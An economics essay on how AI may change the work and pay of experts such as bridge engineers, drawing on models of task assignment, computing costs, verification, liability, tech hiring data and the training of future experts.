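Before AI, a manager with few experts assigns them questions just beyond the routine workers' reach. When AI arrives, the manager at first keeps routine workers on the same questions, because contracts and habits take time to change. AI takes over many of the experts' easier questions and some that nobody used to answer, and the human experts move to less familiar questions. In the long run, the manager reassigns everyone. Routine workers then lose all their work if AI can usefully answer questions at least as far from existing knowledge as they can, and human experts handle only the most unfamiliar questions.

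In the example, a human expert's answer is worth 0.5 more than AI's at a distance of 0.5, but only 0.08 more at 0.2. An engineer who is good at unusual bridges could therefore stay valuable even after her work on ordinary ones was worth little more than AI's. There may not be many unusual bridges, though. The model also leaves out what workers and computing cost, so it can show who does which work but not what they earn.

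The experts' advantage comes entirely from the assumption that AI performs worse than they do far from existing knowledge. If *η* were the same for both, the experts would have no advantage anywhere. Agrawal and colleagues present this gap as a possibility and give no evidence for it. AI has recently solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, which is evidence against such a gap, at least in fields where reasoning alone is enough to solve problems.

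In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on their paper, Garicano (2025) argues that people's pay also depends on whether there is enough computing power for all the problems worth solving, and whether AI can solve them without a person.

If computing is scarce, people are valuable because every problem they solve saves computing. If computing is plentiful and AI can work alone, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems, such as a construction company with the contract for a bridge. If computing is plentiful but every problem still needs some human work, all the income goes to workers. Pay differences between workers shrink, because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has a free and very capable assistant.

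Radiology is Garicano's example of work that still needs a person. Demand for radiologists and their pay have reached record levels, even though the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them, and an AI model beat them on some tests a year later. Garicano argues that liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved in each one. Bridge design is similar, since in the United States a licensed engineer normally has to seal the plans for a public bridge.

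Even if AI can work alone, people who know less than it does may keep their jobs as long as preparing new problems for it is cheap. Suppose a solved problem is worth $1,000 and AI solves 80% of those it attempts, so each attempt is worth $800 on average. If describing the problem, collecting the data and checking the answer cost $300, companies keep finding new problems until computing becomes scarce again, but if these steps cost $800 or more, they stop. Much of an engineer's work is this kind of preparation, such as turning a town's complaint about traffic into a load, span and budget for a bridge.

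### When computing can do everything

In Restrepo's model, a person's pay can't exceed the cost of the computing that could replace them. Restrepo cites estimates that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. If an AI needed the same computing power to replace an engineer, and renting 10^15 operations a second cost $2 an hour (an assumed price), the ceiling on her pay would be $20 an hour at the low end of the range and $2,000 at the high end. An engineer who earns $120 an hour would lose most of her pay under the low ceiling but none of it under the high one.

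The brain is only a rough guide to how much computation AI needs, because AI doesn't have to solve a problem the way a person does. A computer can check the forces in a steel beam with a tiny fraction of the computation a brain uses. Walking across a muddy riverbank to judge where to drill may need much more computation than a brain uses, and AI would also need a robot to do it.

Suppose that replacing an hour of an engineer's work with a machine costs $4 for calculations, $30 for choosing designs, $60 for checking and $90 for work on site, including the robot. She can then earn up to $90 an hour by working on site full time, though she may get less if many other engineers do the same. Restrepo shows that companies may leave some work to people because so many are available that a machine isn't worth its cost.

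A human engineer's pay never falls to zero, because a company that hires her can use the computing power she saves for other work. Workers as a group still earn more than before AI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce today. This second argument weakens if AI competes with workers for land or energy. It also applies only to their total pay, so an engineer's pay can halve while a nurse's doubles.

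The path pay takes to its final level depends on what is holding automation back. If computing is scarce, companies automate each task gradually as they can afford to, and pay changes smoothly. If computing is plentiful but AI still lacks certain abilities, pay can change suddenly. Suppose AI can do everything on a bridge except the final check. Every project then has to wait for one of the few people who can do it, and they might charge $300 an hour. Once AI can check bridges at a computing cost of $60 an hour, their rate drops to $60 almost at once. Very high pay for engineers during the transition would therefore be poor evidence that their pay will stay high.

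### Choosing, testing, checking and signing

A bridge engineer could still charge for whichever of her skills remain scarce. Deciding what to build depends partly on what the town wants, which AI can't settle by itself, but the town can state its wishes without an engineer. The town needs her to say which of those wishes are feasible and to suggest better options, and AI is improving at this kind of judgement.

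When some tasks get cheaper, the tasks that machines can't do tend to take up a larger share of the budget, and soil and load tests probably will too. That helps engineers who know how to run tests. An engineer who has spent 20 years on simulations may see the money go to technicians and drilling companies instead.

Checking may be the most valuable task of all. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the scarce resource becomes people's capacity to verify it. They set the cost of checking a task at

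*w* × *t*/*S*,

where *S* is the checker's experience, *w* is what she charges, and *t* is the time until reality shows whether the work was right. A programmer finds out within seconds that a program won't run. A fatigue crack in a bridge may take 20 years to appear. Experience helps because an expert can foresee the crack without waiting for it.

Experts also charge more. If someone with twice the experience needs half the time but charges 2.3 times as much, the check costs 15% more. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to pay for the best checkers only where a failure would be very expensive for the company itself.

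The formula is an assumption, and it probably exaggerates the cost of slow feedback, because nobody pays an engineer to wait 20 years to see whether a bridge cracks. She, her employer or their insurer carries the risk for that long, and insurance can be much cheaper than two decades of an expert's time. But an insurer has to judge how likely the bridge is to fail, so it needs someone or something to check the design.

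A company is more likely to pay an engineer to check a design if it would bear the loss from a missed fault. Suppose one AI design in 1,000 has a fault that would cause $50 million of damage, and an engineer paid $120 an hour would find it in a 200-hour check. The check costs $24,000 and prevents an expected loss of $50,000, so it is worth doing. But a company that would have to pay only a third of the damages saves less than $17,000 on average, and may skip the check. Demand for engineers' judgement therefore depends partly on liability law. Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability and compulsory insurance for this reason.

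AI could also check the work of AI. One objection is that two similar systems may overlook the same faults. Suppose one design in 1,000 is dangerous. An independent checker that catches 99 faults in 100 would reduce that to one in 100,000, but a checker that shares the designer's blind spots and catches only half would reduce it to one in 2,000. This is a good reason to use a different kind of check, which needn't be human. A load test can reveal a weak beam whoever designed it, and software built on known physics can catch an error in the forces, though neither helps much with a fault that nobody thought to test for.

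Human checkers may also work themselves out of a job. Each time an engineer marks an error in a design made by an AI, she gives the next AI an example to learn from. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". One engineer who refused to do the checking would achieve little, because others would do it for the money.

The remaining reason to pay an engineer is her signature. A client can't sue a computer program, so somebody has to accept responsibility for the bridge. An engineer's savings wouldn't cover a collapse, so the company that employs her and its insurer provide most of the guarantee, and they may keep most of what clients pay for it. A legal requirement for a human signature protects some jobs, but if AI did everything except the final 200 hours of work on each bridge, one engineer could sign off ten bridges a year instead of two. Unless towns built far more bridges,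 they would need only a fifth as many engineers.

### What has happened to engineers' jobs

The best recent figures are for software and technology companies. The *State of Talent Report* (2026) from SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks people's careers, compares recent hiring with hiring in 2019 at 12 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, and at early-stage start-ups.

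| Hiring compared with 2019 | Large technology companies | Start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | −25% | −4% |
| Engineers | −11% | +7% |
| Product managers | −39% | +2% |
| Marketing | −36% | −18% |
| Designers | −48% | −22% |
| New graduates | −65% | −76% |

SignalFire finds that engineers now make up 55% of new hires at large companies, up from 46%, even though coding is one of the things AI does best. Engineers also leave or lose their jobs less often than sales staff or designers. Among engineers, the share who specialise in the parts of a program that users see has fallen by about a quarter since 2022, because others can now build those parts with AI. The share who work on AI itself has grown by 39%. The highest pay packages for senior engineers at these companies now match or exceed those of directors.

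Autor and Thompson's model predicts this pattern of fewer beginners and higher pay at the top when machines take over the easier tasks. SignalFire gives a similar explanation. New graduates used to spend their first year or more on simple code, tests and debugging, and AI now does much of this. Reviewing code has become the bottleneck, and beginners add to the amount of code that needs review.

But AI can't explain the whole decline. Hiring at the large companies peaked in 2022 at 63% above its 2019 level and crashed in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. That was too soon for AI to have replaced many engineers. Interest rates had risen, and companies that had hired too many during the boom stopped hiring, which hurts beginners most. The renewed fall since 2025 fits the AI explanation better, because AI had become much more capable at programming by then. SignalFire invests in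 technology start-ups, so it also has an interest in people believing that small teams can do more with AI.

Using payroll data, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of early-career workers in the US occupations most exposed to generative AI has fallen by about 13% since the technology arrived, while employment of older workers in the same occupations has held steady or grown. An industry-wide slump would explain that difference only if it hit exposed jobs and young workers especially hard. Garicano's slides for *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) cite another study, which found that companies that adopted AI reduced junior employment mainly by hiring more slowly, and promoted more of their existing employees. These companies may have differed from others in ways unrelated to AI.

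Among people who already have jobs, AI often helps beginners most. In a study of 5,179 customer support agents, the least experienced gained the most from an AI assistant. But an assistant that makes each beginner more productive can also reduce the number of beginners a company needs.

Demand for experienced engineers may have held up because software companies never run out of things to build. IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard* quotes the explanation that engineers who finish early can move on to an endless backlog, while other departments have less extra work to turn to. A backlog protects jobs only while each further project is worth more than it costs, but AI also lowers that cost.

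*2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026) describes the problem as a shortage of skills rather than jobs. In its survey, 47% of organisations had too few people for AI work and 40% had too few for cybersecurity. Both shortages could exist at once, because a company can lack security experts and still have no use for a graduate who writes simple code. The report recommends training, which its publisher, the Linux Foundation, sells.

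Enrolment in US computer science programmes has fallen, according to press reports because of AI and the loss of entry-level jobs. But the drop also follows years of very fast growth, and layoffs for any reason would have put students off.

Enrolment reflects what students expect to earn, and they have often been wrong. In 1976 the economist Richard Freeman described a cycle in American engineering in which high starting pay drew in students, who graduated together several years later and pushed pay down. Fewer students then enrolled, which led to a shortage that raised pay again. Today's falling enrolment could lead to a shortage around 2030 if companies still want young programmers then.

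These figures are a weak guide to what will happen to bridge engineers. A software company can release a program the day an AI finishes it and fix the mistakes later. Because a town can't do that with a bridge, its engineers have more physical tests to run and more reason to check the AI's work.

### Who will train the next experts

Engineers learn to judge a bridge design by spending years on easier work alongside an engineer who already can. If a junior engineer costs $100,000 a year and produces drawings worth $80,000, her employer is in effect paying $20,000 a year to train her. If an AI can make the same drawings for $1,000, the cost of training her rises to $99,000 a year. A competitor can still hire her as soon as she is useful, and most juniors couldn't afford to pay for the training themselves.

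*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a growth model of this problem. People spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. Novices do routine work for low pay, pick up tacit knowledge from the experts they work with, and have ideas of their own. When experts decide whether to use a machine instead of a novice, they ignore what later generations would have gained from the novice's training, so they automate too much. If machines are cheap enough, so few novices learn from experts that growth eventually stops.

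If AI automates a fraction *a* of entry-level tasks, Ide calculates that long-run growth falls by

100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *ax*^(1/*θ*))^(*θ*/*T*)]

percentage points a year. Here *g* is growth before AI, *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, *θ* measures how much experts differ in skill, and *T* is the length of each career stage. Ide sets *g* at 2%, *x* at 65%, *θ* at 0.5 and *T* at 20 years.

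| Entry-level tasks automated | Loss of yearly growth | One-time gain from AI | When the loss cancels the gain | Output in 2100 compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 points | 0.71% | Within 15 years | 2.7% lower |
| 30% | 0.35 points | 7% | Within 20 years | 14% lower |

A loss of 0.35 percentage points would cancel most of the extra growth in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, in which AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. But Ide calls the numbers illustrative and leaves out anything AI might do to speed up innovation. Ide also assumes that every entry-level task teaches something and that AI replaces novices instead of helping them.

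The result depends heavily on tacit knowledge's 65% share of growth. That figure comes from research on how knowledge spreads between countries, which differs from how an apprentice learns from an engineer. If the share is half, automating 30% of entry-level tasks lowers growth by 0.2 points instead of 0.35. The share would presumably also shrink if AI did much of the research, because growth would then depend less on what people teach each other. The damage is also smaller if companies create new junior jobs. In a version of the model where replacing the old jobs takes 20 years, growth recovers, but the economy permanently loses enough knowledge to cancel the one-time gain.

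AI can also replace some of the lost training. Experts who learned too little as novices can ask it for advice, though novices who expect this help may put less effort into learning. Catalini and colleagues suggest having trainees practise on realistic cases simulated by AI. A young bridge engineer could examine 500 designs with hidden faults in a year, including some faults her teacher has never seen. Pilots already learn to handle engine failures in simulators. Simulation works less well where nobody understands the real thing well enough to simulate it, as with a technician who can tell from the look of a coating that a battery cell will fail.

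Senior engineers could profit from a lack of successors. Their skill becomes scarcer as colleagues retire, so they can charge more for it until AI can do the same work. A student who starts an engineering degree in 2027 takes a bigger gamble, because she may not be ready to sign off a bridge alone until the mid-2030s. She should earn a great deal if bridges still need human checkers then, since few people her age will be able to do the work. Otherwise, her pay will depend on the cost of computing and what else she can do.

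A government could insure against that uncertainty by paying for some training even if companies won't. Employing 1,000 junior engineers for a year at $99,000 each would cost about $100 million, or a ten-thousandth of what the United States spends on R&D. The country would have wasted most of that money if AI turned out to need no human checkers. But if AI did need them and nobody had trained any, producing experienced ones would take ten years or more, however much the country spent.
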